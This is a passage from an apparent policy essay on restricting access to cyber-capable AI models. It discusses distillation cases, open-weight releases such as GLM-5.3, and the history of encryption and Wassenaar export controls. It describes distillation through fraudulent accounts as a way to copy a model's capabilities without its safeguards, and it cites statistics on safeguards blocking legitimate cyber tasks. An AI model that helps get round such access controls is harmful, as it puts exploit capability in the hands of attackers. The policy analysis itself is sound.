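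The dates make it unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities. Fable was available for about four days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That left about 19 days for copying, which is probably too little time to train such a large model from scratch.

Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model. In another case, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. At that pace, a company could collect about 13 million in 19 days.

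Fable's cyber safeguards would also have made it a poor source of Mythos's hacking skills. That fits K3's failure to complete any of the Chrome exploits. But distillation can copy general programming skill, which also helps with hacking. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that an open release then lets criminals use those capabilities freely.

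The case therefore gives some reason to keep the most capable version of a model from the public. It also shows that limiting access to Mythos can't prevent copying if a competitor can learn from the public version. In April, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China announced a joint investigation into distillation and the use of Chinese models in American products. CyberScoop notes that American developers also trained their models on other people's work, largely without permission. That weakens their complaint about theft, but a copied model can be dangerous regardless of who owned the original data.

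### The case for openness

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic refused to release details of the flaws Mythos had found (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic publishes hashes of its findings, but these don't show how often Mythos fails or whether a cheaper model could find the same flaws.

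Openness could also help defenders who don't qualify for restricted access. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that defenders have more to gain from new tools because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. Saxe wants developers to make their best closed models widely available while monitoring them for abuse, and to publish the weights of more models.

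This argument is strongest for companies that can fix the flaws they find. A small water company has no programmers to repair its control system, however good its model is. Meserole warned that cheap automated attacks could make such companies worth targeting for the first time. Free scanning isn't available to everyone either. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* accepts established open-source projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security, and new projects typically don't qualify. The maker of a small commercial program could scan its code with GLM-5.3 instead.

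Limits on access also concentrate power in a few American companies and the US government. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers wouldn't have lost access to it in the June shutdown. Nobody can raise the model's price either, though the hospital has to pay for the hardware and maintain the model itself.

Restrictions on models can also prevent legitimate research. In one test of 50 cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access, according to The Hacker News. They blocked none for users in the tier that allows authorised attacks, but individuals can't apply for that tier. An independent researcher who wants to study how AI carries out attacks may therefore have to use an open model.

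### Nobody can recall open weights

The most important reply is that publishing weights is permanent, while a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain.

Waiting achieves less if another developer publishes a similar model anyway. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) feared that Congress or the White House might ban open models, deliberately or by accident. An American ban would mainly leave people who need an open model with only foreign ones to choose from, and it wouldn't remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer.

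There is little public evidence so far about how much harm the strongest open models have caused. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays Lambert's argument that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak reassurance, because attacks are hard to trace to a model and can take months to discover.

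Later that month, software makers and researchers disclosed a wave of critical flaws that became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But disclosing a flaw can be a success for defenders, and Lambert thought the rush to repair these flaws looked like "the system working".

Developers could also delay publishing weights while selected defenders use the model, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3. In the example of 10,000 flaws, a three-month delay would let defenders fix two-thirds of them at a monthly repair rate of 30 percent, but only about a tenth at 3 percent. A legal requirement to wait would therefore work much better if somebody also paid for repairs, and it would not apply to developers outside the legislature's jurisdiction.

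### Encryption exports in the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Many sold a weaker version abroad with 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke one of these keys in about eight days. Foreign companies could write strong encryption themselves, so the rules did more to weaken ordinary customers' security than to keep encryption from determined adversaries.

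Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court decided, so the case never produced a final ruling on the old system.

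The weak keys remained a security risk long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using export-grade encryption that developers had never removed. A law that forces AI developers to weaken their models for some users could cause similar lasting problems.

Governments have a better reason to restrict models that write exploits than to restrict encryption. Encryption mainly protects information and can't break into a hospital by itself, while a model that writes exploits can harm people who never chose to use it. Limits on models can also work for longer, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, but few companies can train a frontier model. GLM-5.3 suggests that these limits still work for months rather than decades.

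Bernstein's argument about speech may not apply to AI models either. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of model weights that way. A developer that wants to publish weights could still argue that the government is restraining publication. A customer who wants to use Mythos would have a much weaker claim, because Anthropic hasn't published the model and has no general duty to sell it.

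### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate export controls, added rules on "intrusion software". The members wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The rules covered systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it.

Security researchers noticed that this wording could also cover their work. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, a researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to send a detailed exploit for the hospital booking program to its maker in Berlin. After hundreds of objections, the department dropped the proposal and the United States went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities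 or respond to cyberattacks. The American rules took effect in 2022, with further exceptions for security work.

A law on access to AI models could make the same mistake if it restricted everything that might help an attacker. Congress could avoid this by exempting vulnerability reports and incident response from the start. The exemption is easier to apply when a researcher emails an exploit to a software maker, because the purpose is clear. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer has to decide whether to give someone access before seeing what they will do with it.

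The Wassenaar rules are also a poor template for controlling open models. They generally don't cover software that anyone can freely obtain, and China isn't a member, so they would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.
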